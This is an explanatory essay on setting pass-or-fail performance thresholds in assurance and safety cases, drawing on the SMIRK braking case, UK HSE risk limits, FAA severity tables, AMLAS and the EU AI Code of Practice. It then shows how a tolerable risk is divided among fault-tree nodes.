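# Pass-or-fail performance thresholds in assurance cases

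## Assurance argument trees and what it means for a node to pass

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated environment. Its author starts with one broad claim, such as "this braking system is acceptably safe on rural roads in daylight", and breaks it into narrower claims until a test result, an analysis or some other record can support each one. When the broad claim concerns safety, engineers usually call the argument a safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to Britain's nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil, the railways and, most recently, high-rise housing followed, each after its own disasters. Engineers now write such cases for AI components in cars, aircraft and hospitals, and interest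 in writing them for general-purpose AI models is growing.

The review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan in 2006 showed how a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopt safety cases because the approach looks sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works. Arguably, part of the problem is that it is hard to fail a narrative argument. One remedy is to set a minimum acceptable performance for each claim before the results come in. This requires defining what it means for one piece of an argument to pass.

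### A small tree

SMIRK is a demonstration emergency-braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. A radar picks up an object ahead, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and a second network rejects images unlike those in the training data. Its developers published a complete safety case for the pedestrian-recognition part in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). Cut down to two branches, the argument runs like this:

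- Top claim: SMIRK brakes if, and only if, the car is about to hit a pedestrian.
  - Subclaim A: SMIRK does not miss pedestrians.
    - Test: within 50 metres, missed pedestrians come to no more than 7% of images.
  - Subclaim B: SMIRK does not brake for things that are not pedestrians ("ghost braking").
    - Test: within 80 metres, false detections come to no more than 0.1% of images.

Every element here is a node. The top claim is the root, the two subclaims are its children, and each test is a leaf because nothing lies below it. The full case has further branches for requirements on speed, position error and robustness.

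Two notations dominate assurance cases. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which grew out of work at the University of York in the early 1990s, shows claims as rectangles called goals and references to evidence as circles called solutions. Claims-arguments-evidence (CAE), developed by the firm Adelard, has much the same parts. According to Rushby's *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015), the main visible differences are the shapes and the direction of the arrows, but CAE also places more stress on justifying each step and GSN more on structure. Neither notation determines whether a claim has enough support, so any pass-or-fail threshold is an addition to the diagram. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) leaves the reader to decide whether the top claim has enough support.

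"Tree" is also a slight simplification. In a strict tree, no node has more than one parent, whereas GSN allows several, so long as no claim ends up supporting itself. This makes the structure a directed acyclic graph. A node may have several parents because one piece of evidence often bears on more than one claim. SMIRK's developers ran both tests above on the same set of labelled images, so an error in the labels would damage both branches, and the two results are not independent.

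It is harder to say how common sharing is in practice. Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, compiled several public collections, of which the largest human-written one contains 39 cases for drones. Those cases average 28.25 nodes and 27.27 links. A strict tree has one link fewer than it has nodes, so the whole collection has about one link more than 39 trees of the same size would. But each case covers a single requirement, in a format meant for trees. An argument about a whole product offers many more chances to use the same test twice.

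### Three questions in one

"Does this node pass?" can mean three things, and a node can get a yes to one and a no to another.

Most people take a node to pass when the system performs well enough. For example, on SMIRK's independent verification images, the pedestrian network alone made 330 false detections in 158,066 images within 80 metres. This rate of 0.21% exceeded the 0.1% limit, so the ghost-braking test failed. With the second network switched on, the count fell to 23, or 0.015%, and the test passed.

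A system may score well in a test that provides little evidence for the claim. All of SMIRK's results come from the simulator. By the developers' own account, barely anything varied within the scenarios apart from moving clouds, and every pedestrian had the same radar signature. The developers make claims only about SMIRK in that simulator, and the evidence for those is good. If someone rewrote the claim to cover real roads, the score would still be 0.015% and the node would still meet its limit, but the evidence would be too weak to justify believing the claim.

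The same working group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) requires an assurance case to make this distinction, with criteria for acceptable performance and separate criteria for acceptable confidence in that performance. It also adopts the definition of "claim" from ISO/IEC 15026, an international standard, under which a full claim limits both the value of a property and the uncertainty about whether the value lies within those limits. By this definition, "False detections are below 0.1%" is incomplete because it doesn't limit the uncertainty. Where no test can establish whether the value is within its limits, reviewers have to score the confidence itself, and several methods exist for doing so.

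The inference from children to parent can also fail when every child is true, as it did in SMIRK's system tests. The developers simulated 25 scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course, and a run passed if SMIRK started emergency braking. SMIRK started braking at the first possible camera frame in all 25, but two runs still ended in a collision. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car hit the pedestrian at 15.99 metres per second. In the other, braking slowed the car from 11 to about 3 metres per second.

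The node rightly passed as a test of "SMIRK starts braking in time to meet its requirement". The developers' top claim concerns when braking starts, and they state openly that some collisions are unavoidable. The same node would not be enough to support a parent claim such as "SMIRK prevents collisions with pedestrians", which also requires the pedestrian to come into view early enough for the brakes to work. At 20 metres, with the car and runner closing at about 19 metres per second, there was roughly one second to brake.

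In logic, an argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The performance and evidence questions concern the premises. The inference question concerns validity, which cannot be determined from a test score.

Specialists disagree about how strict that last check should be. Rushby wants reviewers to weigh evidence that directly supports a claim against a threshold, and to treat the claim as settled if the evidence meets it. When claims support another claim, he wants the children to logically guarantee the parent. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group accepts that most real arguments are inductive, meaning that the children make the parent likely without guaranteeing it, and recommends a separate confidence argument explaining why the step is good enough. Rushby himself calls his rule radical and leaves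 open whether it is feasible. The rule is useful for setting thresholds because an author who has to close every logical gap in the collision example must write down the missing premise about warning time, and can then give that premise its own test.

### From appetite to verdict

A threshold should come from the amount of harm people are prepared to accept. Six terms describe how to derive it. Suppose a company wants an AI assistant to answer its staff's questions about company policy, and expects 5,000 questions a month.

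| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk appetite | The amount and kind of risk an organisation is willing to take in general | "We accept some errors from tools that save staff time" |
| Risk tolerance | The most risk of a particular kind that it will accept, stated so that it can be exceeded | At most 100 answers a month with invented content |
| Acceptance criterion | The rule for when the top claim counts as met | The expected number of such answers, at 5,000 questions a month, is 100 or fewer |
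| Threshold | The minimum (or maximum) value at which a node passes | At least 98% of answers free of invention |
| Score | The measured or calculated value | 975 of 1,000 sampled answers, or 97.5% |
| Verdict | The result of comparing score with threshold | Fail |

The appetite statement guides the board, but nobody could show that the assistant had violated it. The tolerance is the first line to set a numerical limit. At a score of 97.5%, the assistant would give 125 bad answers a month, exceeding the limit of 100. The calculation is short because a single node uses the entire tolerance. With several sources of harm, each would get a share of the tolerance, so each threshold would have to be tighter.

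The 98% figure echoes an example from Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), who propose in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* that AI systems be checked continuously against a tree of thresholds. In their example, an organisation must mitigate hallucination (a model's invented content) in 98% of observed events, and they say that this rate represents the organisation's risk appetite. In the table's terms, the 98% is a threshold, several steps removed from the appetite. The difference matters when someone asks why the number is 98 and not 95. Replying "That is our appetite" only restates the number, whereas the staff who would receive the answers can argue about a tolerance of 100 a month.

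An acceptance criterion is also easy to confuse with a threshold. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) distinguishes them under ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise without any component breaking. The developer picks a benchmark, derives an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk of a given harm, and only then chooses test methods and translates the criterion into validation targets with pass/fail rules. The criterion does not depend on the test method, so a company that moves from track tests to simulation needs new thresholds but keeps its criterion.

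A top claim may need more than one criterion. For automated vehicles, *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) distinguishes a global criterion for statistics over all driving from scenario-based criteria for the risk in particular situations. A vehicle could have a good overall record and still respond badly to pedestrians who step out from behind parked vans.

### What a verdict gives and what it discards

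The decision whether to release a system has few possible outcomes. Waymo, the driverless-car company, explained in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) that it needs a discrete determination of readiness at certain points, such as releasing a new software version or taking the human out of the driver's seat. If it has not established readiness, it delays the step and works on the problems. A narrative argument can inform such a decision, but it does not fix what would count against release, as a threshold does if people set it before they see the score. SMIRK's false-detection rate of 0.21% could easily be described as "very low" in prose, but it is about twice a limit of 0.1%, so even reviewers with opposite instincts about the system would have to agree that it fails that limit.

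A pass-or-fail verdict does not show how far the score was from the threshold. When SMIRK's developers switched on the second network, the ghost-braking test went from fail to pass, but misses within 50 metres rose almost eighteenfold, from 165 images (0.18%) to 2,927 (3.2%). The missed-pedestrian test still passed because its limit was 7%, so the verdicts alone show only an improvement.

Even the margin between a score and its threshold can mislead readers who don't know how the score was calculated. With the second network on, SMIRK's pedestrian detection rate was 94.4%, narrowly above the required 93%. But the developers divided by all images, including those without a pedestrian, so a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3%. Over the images that contained a pedestrian, the rate was 98.0%. The overall score also obscured a weaker result. The rate for partly hidden pedestrians was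 78%, but they made up only 1,031 of 208,884 images, so they barely affected the average.

A verdict also omits the uncertainty of the measurement. SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios tested. The developers had chosen those 25 from 2,430 possible combinations of distance, speed, angle and other parameters, so that every pair of values occurred at least once. Passing all 2,430 would have produced the same 100% and the same verdict, but with much stronger evidence.

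Thresholds are still worth using despite both losses, but the score and sample size should be reported with the verdict. Waymo's engineers do roughly this in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022). They treat the comparison with the acceptance criteria as their primary result, then run further analyses to interpret it, which may change the scope or scale of driverless operation. Lupo and colleagues recover a little of the lost detail by reporting the top claim as red, amber or green. In their worked example, green starts at 0.90 and red lies below 0.80, so a score of 0.85 is amber, a warning.

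### The order of work

The origin of SMIRK's 93% threshold shows why the order of the steps matters. The developers took the figure from a worked example in AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring machine-learning components, then checked it empirically in a feasibility analysis and later in system tests. That is a sensible way to start with a simulator demonstrator, but if a car on sale passed a threshold chosen this way, it would still be unclear how many injuries the permitted misses would cause and whether anyone had agreed to accept them.

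Working from the risk downwards avoids this. The organisation first sets the tolerable risk for the top claim, in units of harm. It divides that risk among the nodes to give each one a threshold, then tests each node with enough data to trust the result. It combines the results into a verdict on each parent, up to the root. When a node fails, someone has to change the argument, the system or the way people use it. Some thresholds stay in force after release as safety performance indicators, which the operator monitors through the system's life. Finally, the organisation reviews the thresholds, since the first set will rest partly on guesses about how often hazards occur and how much harm they do.

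## Setting the tolerable risk for the top claim

To define a tolerable risk, developers have to specify a harm, the people who might suffer it, and a unit of exposure such as a year or a mile. "One death per 100 million miles" and "one chance in 10,000 a year for each resident" are both usable limits, but the same vehicle can meet one and fail the other. Developers can take such a figure from a regulator, the system they want to replace, human performance, an industry's severity table or their own board.

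An invented example helps to compare them. A town plans to replace its minibuses with driverless shuttles. The shuttles will cover 500,000 miles a year at 10 miles per hour, which takes 50,000 hours. About 2,000 people regularly walk along the route. The present drivers kill one pedestrian per 100 million miles, or one every 200 years at this mileage. Each fatal accident kills one person.

### Fixed limits and the duty to go further

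The best-known fixed limits come from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons. Risks in the bottom region are "broadly acceptable," and inspectors would not usually ask for them to be reduced further. Risks in between are tolerable if the people responsible keep them "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

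HSE draws the upper line for the risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public. The lower line is 1 in a million a year for both. Under a separate criterion for large accidents, an event that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year.

A fixed limit protects the individual, because benefits for many people cannot then justify a very high risk to a few. But HSE concedes that its upper limits "rarely bite", because they suit the activities that are hardest to control and most industries do much better. In 1999/2000, the death rate in construction was 1 in 21,438, about a twentieth of the limit for workers. The limits also began with nuclear power stations, and HSE warned early on that other industries need not have precisely the same ones. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues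 argue in *Risk tolerability targets* that people now misunderstand and misapply such targets.

On the shuttle route, a risk of 1 in 10,000 for each of 2,000 people comes to 0.2 deaths a year, or one every five years. A shuttle 40 times as dangerous as the present drivers would therefore stay within the limit.

The duty to reduce risk further is supposed to close that gap. It rests on a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, under which an employer may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five staff bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not. Inspectors settle most cases by checking for recognised good practice. If there is none, as may happen with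 new technology, they compare costs and benefits directly. As a rule of thumb, HSE's nuclear inspectors start from a cost-to-benefit ratio of up to three for risks to workers, two for low risks to the public and ten for high ones.

Suppose engineers estimate that the shuttles would kill 0.02 pedestrians a year, an annual risk of 1 in 100,000 for each person, which falls in the middle region. A second sensor would halve this risk, preventing 0.1 deaths over ten years. If the analysis values a prevented death at £2 million, the benefit is £200,000. A sensor costing £300,000 would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the town should still fit it because the cost is only 1.5 times the benefit. If the sensor cost £3 million, or 15 times the benefit, the town could refuse.

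Even with the sensor, the shuttles would kill 0.01 pedestrians a year, twice as many as the present drivers do. An ALARP argument reveals this increase only if keeping the drivers is one of the available measures considered.

In an assurance case, ALARP adds the claim that "no further reasonably practicable measure remains", which no test score can settle. The evidence is a list of the measures considered, with the cost and benefit of each one rejected. A reviewer can reject the claim by finding one reasonably practicable measure missing from the list. This still requires judgement, because HSE has no formula for when a measure's cost becomes grossly disproportionate to its benefit and does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the sole argument.

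### No worse than the present system, or than a competent person

Tolerable risk can be set by comparison with an existing system or risk, which avoids having to decide how many deaths are tolerable in the abstract. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) lists several such comparisons. French law requires a new railway system to be at least as safe overall as comparable existing ones. Makers of new medical devices in the United States must show that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. The principle of minimum endogenous mortality uses the natural death rate of the group least likely to die as its baseline and forbids any significant increase in that group's risk.

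A limit based on the present system is easy to defend because people already live with that system, but it is less useful where nobody has examined the system. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers often judge AI against human or automated systems that nobody ever formally certified. Their case study is an AI system that evaluates government tenders. If nobody has measured how often officials misjudge tenders, a limit of "no worse than the officials" provides no number to test against.

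A comparison should limit the total harm as well as the error rate, because an AI system may handle far more cases. If 0.2% of letters contain errors, an office that sends 10,000 letters a year sends 20 with errors, while an AI system that sends 200,000 sends 400. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) warn in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that minor risks may become intolerable when AI replicates them on a vast scale.

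When an AI takes over a person's task, the natural comparison is with a person. Dong and colleagues call average human performance a promising basis for the safety targets of many systems that use machine learning. But average performance is a different standard from competent performance. If drunk drivers covered 2% of the miles and caused 30% of the deaths, sober drivers would have a death rate about 29% below the overall average. A system could then be safer than the overall average but less safe than the average for sober drivers.

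A single person may also be the wrong unit of comparison. If two radiologists read every scan today, an AI system that matches one radiologist and replaces both would lower the standard of care.

It is also unsettled whether matching human drivers is enough. Dong and colleagues cite studies of self-driving cars whose targets range from parity with human drivers to a hundredfold improvement. Bloomfield and Rushby report a judgement that deaths caused by autonomous vehicles are 100 times less tolerable than deaths from accidents that human drivers initiate. Applying that factor to the shuttles would move the limit from one death in 200 years to one in 20,000 years.

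### Severity tables

Civil aviation sets a limit for each class of effect instead of one for the whole aircraft. The current US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, gives these limits for large aircraft. It replaced a 1988 version.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | About 10^-3 |
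| Major | Significant loss of margin, possible injuries | About 10^-5 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, death or serious injury to a few people | About 10^-7 |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 10^-9 |

Once engineers know how bad a failure would be, the table gives them a limit, which is the same for every manufacturer. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the bottom row comes from a limit for the whole aircraft, whose systems together should cause fewer than one accident in 10 million hours, or 10^-7 per hour. If about 100 different failures could each cause a fatal accident, each one is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or 10^-9 per hour.

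The figure of 100 is an assumption, and it affects the expected number of accidents. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours, one type of failure at the limit of 10^-9 per flight hour would be expected to occur 0.06 times over the life of the fleet. This fits the FAA's description of such failures as not anticipated to occur at all. If there were 100 types of failure, all at the limit, they would be expected to cause six accidents.

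The FAA began to assign these numbers in 1982, mainly so that the spread of safety-critical systems would not make catastrophic accidents more likely than before. It treats them as guidelines, and a design that meets them may still fail. The FAA does not allow a design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. It also generally considers a calculation alone insufficient to show that a failure is "extremely improbable".

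The FAA accepts a different kind of evidence for design and software mistakes in complex systems, which comes from planned checks on how engineers specify, build and verify those systems. The checks are more rigorous where the effects of a mistake would be worse. Anyone who applies 10^-9 to a neural network without such checks is using only part of the FAA's method.

### Bands approved by a board

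Where no regulator or industry table covers the harm, an organisation's board can approve its own risk bands. For the assistant that answers staff questions about company policy, the board might rate up to 50 invented answers a month as green, 51 to 100 as amber and more than 100 as red. The board controls the budget and can act on the result.

The weakness is that nothing outside the company determines the numbers. The middle, amber band also needs a consequence, such as a 30-day deadline to get back to green, because without one it is a pass. HSE's middle region carries a duty to reduce the risk further.

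For the shuttles, the external rules give these limits:

| Rule | Tolerable fatal accidents a year | One accident every |
|---|---|---|
| UK upper limit for the public | 0.2 | 5 years |
| Same rate as the present drivers | 0.005 | 200 years |
| Aviation's "hazardous" row, per hour of driving | 0.005 for each type of failure | 200 years for each type of failure |
| UK "broadly acceptable" line | 0.002 | 500 years |
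| 100 times safer than the present drivers | 0.00005 | 20,000 years |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of 4,000. No test of the shuttle can show which row is right, so the assurance case has to record which rule its authors chose and why.

### What AMLAS tells developers to do

AMLAS, the York method from which SMIRK's developers took their 93% threshold, treats the acceptable risk as an input that domain experts or regulations supply (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*). The guidance names three sources of acceptance criteria: an existing system, with a threshold that may lie above or below its current performance; existing standards for safety-critical systems; and the views of stakeholders, including domain experts and users, who know the setting well. Those views may rest on science, law and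 ethics, personal experience or lessons from similar systems that failed.

For AI that screens X-ray images for cancer, Hawkins and colleagues would express the acceptable risk as rates of true and false positives. These rates should depend on how well human experts do the same task and on how closely someone checks the AI's output.

The AMLAS argument then assumes that the safety requirements passed to the machine-learning component are correct. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson et al., 2025) makes the same assumption. A developer can therefore complete every AMLAS step with a poor target. The AMLAS guidance offers its worked examples only as clarification, so a number from an example still needs support from one of the three sources.

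### Risk and capability thresholds for general-purpose AI

A general-purpose AI model has no fixed route or hours of use. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that safety is a property of a system in its environment, but the developer of such a model does not know most of the environments where people will use it. One proposal is to set a risk threshold anyway, by stating the highest acceptable probability of a given harm and estimating whether the model exceeds it. The alternative is to use a capability threshold as a proxy for the risk. This threshold is based on what the model can do in tests, such as carrying out a cyberattack on a water company without expert help.

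Suppose, for illustration, that the tolerable risk from one model is 0.01 extra successful attacks a year. If 50 groups a year would use the model in an attempt, it may raise each group's chance of success by at most 0.02 percentage points. If only five would, the limit is 0.2 points. Estimates of the number of groups could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but testers can quickly find out what the model does in a simulated attack.

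Readers cannot tell from a capability threshold how much harm its author accepts. The threshold also does not account for safeguards, although a very capable model with strong safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker one with none. Even a rough risk calculation helps, because without one nobody can argue for raising or lowering the threshold.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. It is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. Its safety chapter covers models that pose "systemic" (large-scale) risks. For each such risk, companies that sign the Code must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, and may add risk estimates or other measures. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has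 reached. A company may use other criteria only if tiers do not suit the risk and the risk is not on the Code's list of specified risks.

Companies must also justify how the tiers keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. They must include a safety margin in case capabilities improve after the assessment, tests miss some of what the model can do, or people get around the safeguards. They may proceed with development, release or use only if they find the risks acceptable. Otherwise they must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again.

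The Code therefore requires capability tiers for the specified risks but makes a numerical risk threshold optional. Companies must estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but they can express the estimates as grades such as "moderate". The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which compares company policies with the Code, paraphrases the same provision as requiring "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk". This wording is stronger than the Code's July 2025 text. The Code contains no figure for acceptable risk, so two companies could follow the same procedure and accept very different amounts of risk.

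The institute's November 2025 comparison of eight developers lists safety frameworks for five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) and none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance with the Act, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website.

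### Who should decide

The shuttle operator saves on wages and the passengers get a service, but the pedestrians bear the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby call the tolerability of risk a social and political issue that depends on who bears the risks and who gets the benefits. In Britain, a public inquiry into nuclear safety led HSE to publish its approach to tolerable risk. The Open University teaches that scientists measure risks and society as a whole decides which ones are tolerable, with no group entitled to a greater say.

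HSE's limits already reflect this concern. The limit for the public, who may have to bear a risk for the benefit of society as a whole, is ten times stricter than the limit for workers. AMLAS is weaker here because the stakeholders it mentions are people with a deep understanding of the setting, such as experts and users, and a pedestrian may be neither.

A regulator or elected authority should set the limit where one has the power to do so. Elsewhere, the developer should propose a limit to representatives of the people exposed, in terms they can judge, such as deaths per year on this route. The board can then choose a stricter limit but not a looser one. Not every exposed person needs a veto, because someone who gains nothing from the shuttles might reject any risk, and HSE's approach allows risks below the upper limit in return for wider benefits such as jobs or electricity.

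The EU Code requires much less. A company must describe whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence its decision to proceed, but it could comply by saying that they don't. *Indicator Risk Governance* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) notes that the company must also assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the organisation, but this only settles who decides within the company.

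### Harms with no agreed unit

Deaths are easy to count, but different kinds of death are hard to combine into one measure of harm. HSE found no generally agreed weights for comparing the death of a child with that of an elderly person, or a death from a dreaded disease such as cancer with other deaths. Unfairness and loss of privacy have no basic unit to count. A threshold for these harms can still limit something observable that the people affected accept as a sign of the harm.

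Choosing what to measure is the main part of setting a threshold. Suppose an AI system screens job applicants, and 50 of 100 applicants in group A are qualified, compared with 30 of 100 in group B. A system that made no mistakes would select 50% of group A and 30% of group B. It would fail a rule that selection rates may differ by at most 10 percentage points, but it would pass a limit on the difference in wrongful rejections. Someone who believes that group B had fewer chances to qualify may still prefer the first rule, and statistics can't settle that disagreement.

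A limit on the difference between groups' error rates also needs a limit on the rates themselves. If the screen wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants in group A and 14% in group B, it fails a limit of 2 percentage points on the difference. The developer could pass by making the screen worse for group A until both rates were 14%. A second rule, that neither rate may exceed 10%, prevents this.

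For privacy, the limit could be that at most one answer in 100,000 reveals someone else's personal details, with a stricter limit for medical details. Where counting is impossible, the limit can be a written grade, provided its description is specific enough for two reviewers to reach the same grade independently.

These criteria should stay separate from the safety criterion, so that a good accident record cannot offset a privacy failure. A risk that is low on average can still be unfair, as HSE found with domestic gas. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1,510,000 members of the public a year, which is below the "broadly acceptable" line. HSE still took firm enforcement action, because some landlords were saving money by skipping simple safety checks, which put their tenants, often young people, at risk.

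### Limits copied from the system's own performance

The policy assistant scored 97.5% against a threshold of 98% and failed. If its developers had run the test first and then chosen 97% as a "realistic" threshold, it would have passed, even though 97% allows 150 invented answers a month and the company had agreed to tolerate 100. If it had scored 93%, they might have chosen 92% for the same reason. A system can't fail a threshold that is set below its score, so passing is no evidence that the risk is tolerable.

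The error is harder to see when the "existing system" is an earlier version of the same product. If each release is allowed to be half a percentage point worse than the last, six releases can take the assistant from 98% to 95%, and from 100 invented answers a month to 250, without failing any comparison. Comparing every release with the same reference prevents this drift.

Under the EU Code, a company whose model reaches the top tier could similarly add a higher one and again satisfy the rule that one tier must remain unreached. But it would have to justify the new tier and explain the change in a dated changelog, which is a good place for a reviewer to start.

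Existing performance can be a legitimate source for a limit when people with the authority to accept the risk have done so. HSE based its criterion for accidents with 50 or more deaths on the risk from the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament had discussed the reports on those installations, and ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE then used the figure to judge other sites. What is achievable also matters in ALARP, where it can require a developer to go below the limit but cannot raise it.

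To find the error, a reviewer can ask the author to derive the threshold again from the tolerable harm, without using any test scores. For the assistant, 100 bad answers in 5,000 is 2%, so the threshold is 98%. This check is most urgent when the threshold is just below the score or is stated only in the units of the test. It also helps to check whether the threshold was set after the first results, although that doesn't necessarily make it wrong. The team may have done the derivation late, in which case someone who has not seen the scores should arrive at the same number.

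## Dividing the top-level target among the nodes

### From tolerated harms to a success rate

A tolerance such as "two harmed patients a year" applies to a whole system, whereas a test of one component usually gives a success rate. Three numbers connect them: the uses per year (N), the share of failures that cause harm (h) and the harms tolerated per year (R). A system with success rate s fails N × (1 − s) times a year and causes N × (1 − s) × h harms. To keep the harms at or below R, the success rate must be at least

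1 − R / (N × h)

Suppose a health service wants an AI system to turn a million scanned prescriptions a year (N = 1,000,000) into instructions for its pharmacies. One wrong instruction in 100 harms a patient (h = 0.01), and the service will tolerate two harmed patients a year (R = 2). The system may then fail in at most 2 of every 10,000 uses, so the threshold is 99.98%.

A threshold of 98% for a system that reads doctors' handwriting would allow 20,000 wrong instructions and 200 harmed patients a year, 100 times the tolerance. The same threshold was right for the staff policy assistant because every bad answer there counted as a harm (h = 1).

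Of the three values, h usually has the weakest support. If 5% of wrong instructions harmed a patient instead of 1%, a system that scored exactly 99.98% would harm ten patients a year, and the threshold would have to rise to 99.996%. If the service doubles the number of prescriptions, the permitted failure rate halves, even though the system is unchanged. The assurance case should therefore state N and h as claims, each with its own evidence.

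Road-vehicle engineers split h into several factors. An annex to ISO 21448 multiplies the rate of a hazardous behaviour by the probabilities that someone is exposed to it, that nobody averts the accident, and that the result is severe. For the driverless shuttles, the limit is the present drivers' rate of one death in 10 million hours. If a pedestrian is within reach in 10% of a shuttle's drifts towards the kerb, the pedestrian and the shuttle fail to avoid each other in 20% of those cases, and 5% of the collisions are fatal, then one drift in 1,000 kills someone. The shuttles may therefore drift once in 10,000 hours, or five times a year.

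Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, find three faults in the annex. First, each probability should depend on everything that came before it, but the annex omits some of those conditions. For example, the chance that a collision is fatal depends on how the shuttle was moving when it drifted. Second, the annex assumes the probabilities are known from field data, although the vehicle's own choices affect them. A car that uses motorways more often, for instance, will spend more time behind trucks. Third, the annex allows for only one hazardous behaviour per harm. For example, ice sliding off a truck may hit the car behind because the car was following too closely or because it swerved badly. Both behaviours lead to the same injuries, so their combined risk has to stay within the same tolerance.

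### Failures that share a budget

Engineers usually divide a tolerance with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event at the top down to the component failures that could cause it. They join failures with an OR gate if any one of them is enough, and with an AND gate if all of them must happen together.

The budget for an OR gate can be divided among the failures under it so that their shares add up to the total. This is safe because the probability that at least one failure occurs is never greater than the sum of their separate probabilities, even if the failures are related. Putze and colleagues use this fact to repair the annex. They list every known combination of trigger, behaviour and event that leads to a harm, then add the probabilities. If some of the failures overlap, the sum overestimates the true total.

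Giving each child the parent's threshold is a mistake. Suppose the prescription system can get the drug, the dose or the timing wrong. If each of the three is allowed to fail at a rate of 0.0002, together they can fail at a rate of 0.0006, which would harm six patients a year at the assumed harm rate.

It is better to divide the harms than the failures, since some failures are worse than others:

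| Failure | Harms allowed a year | Share of failures that cause harm | Highest failure rate | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug | 1.0 | 5% | 0.00002 | 99.998% |
| Wrong dose | 0.6 | 1% | 0.00006 | 99.994% |
| Wrong timing | 0.2 | 0.1% | 0.0002 | 99.98% |
| Causes not on the list | 0.2 | Unknown | None set | None set |

The three failure rates add up to 0.00028, which is more than the original 0.0002, but the expected harm is still no more than two patients a year. An equal split is one option and is easy to defend, but it may require an expensive improvement in one component while another already does better than its target requires.

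The last row reserves a tenth of the tolerance because Putze and colleagues' bound holds only if harm arises solely through the listed combinations, and no list is certain to be complete. The size of the reserve is a matter of judgement.

Developers can also divide a budget by situation. In *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a method for analysing errors in AI-based driving, an acceptance criterion may limit the probability of a hazardous behaviour given a particular set of conditions. The overall risk then depends on how often those conditions occur. If 10% of prescriptions arrive as blurred faxes, the system could fail on 0.1% of faxes and 0.01% of clean scans, for a total of 0.00019, just under the original limit of 0.0002. But patients whose doctors use a fax machine would face ten times the risk of everyone else. The total doesn't show this difference, but a separate cap on the failure rate in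 each situation would make it visible.

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) measured how much an object detector's average performance can differ from its performance in particular conditions. They tested the detector on driving images containing 24,650 people, and it found about 65% of them. It also found 65% in clear daylight, but 58% on rainy nights and only 5 of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. The detector would meet a 60% threshold overall but fail it on rainy nights.

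For the foggy scenes, Herd and colleagues estimate a success rate of 25%, slightly above the raw 23%, because their method combines the data with a starting assumption. When they varied that assumption from pessimistic to optimistic, the estimate ranged from 22% to 28%. In clear daylight, with 4,242 people, the same change had almost no effect. Dividing a target into many situations therefore requires enough data in each one to test its own threshold.

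### Backup channels and common causes

Engineers multiply the probabilities under an AND gate, which makes backup components look attractive. Suppose the health service finds that its AI model misreads one prescription in 100, so it adds a second model with the same error rate. A wrong instruction gets through only if both models fail. If their failures are independent, this happens once in 10,000 prescriptions, which is half the permitted rate.

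Independence is a strong condition, because both models may have learned from the same mislabelled scans, or both may fail when a crease runs through the dose. If a tenth of each model's failures come from a common cause that makes both fail at once, and the rest are independent, the rate at which both models fail is 0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.0011.

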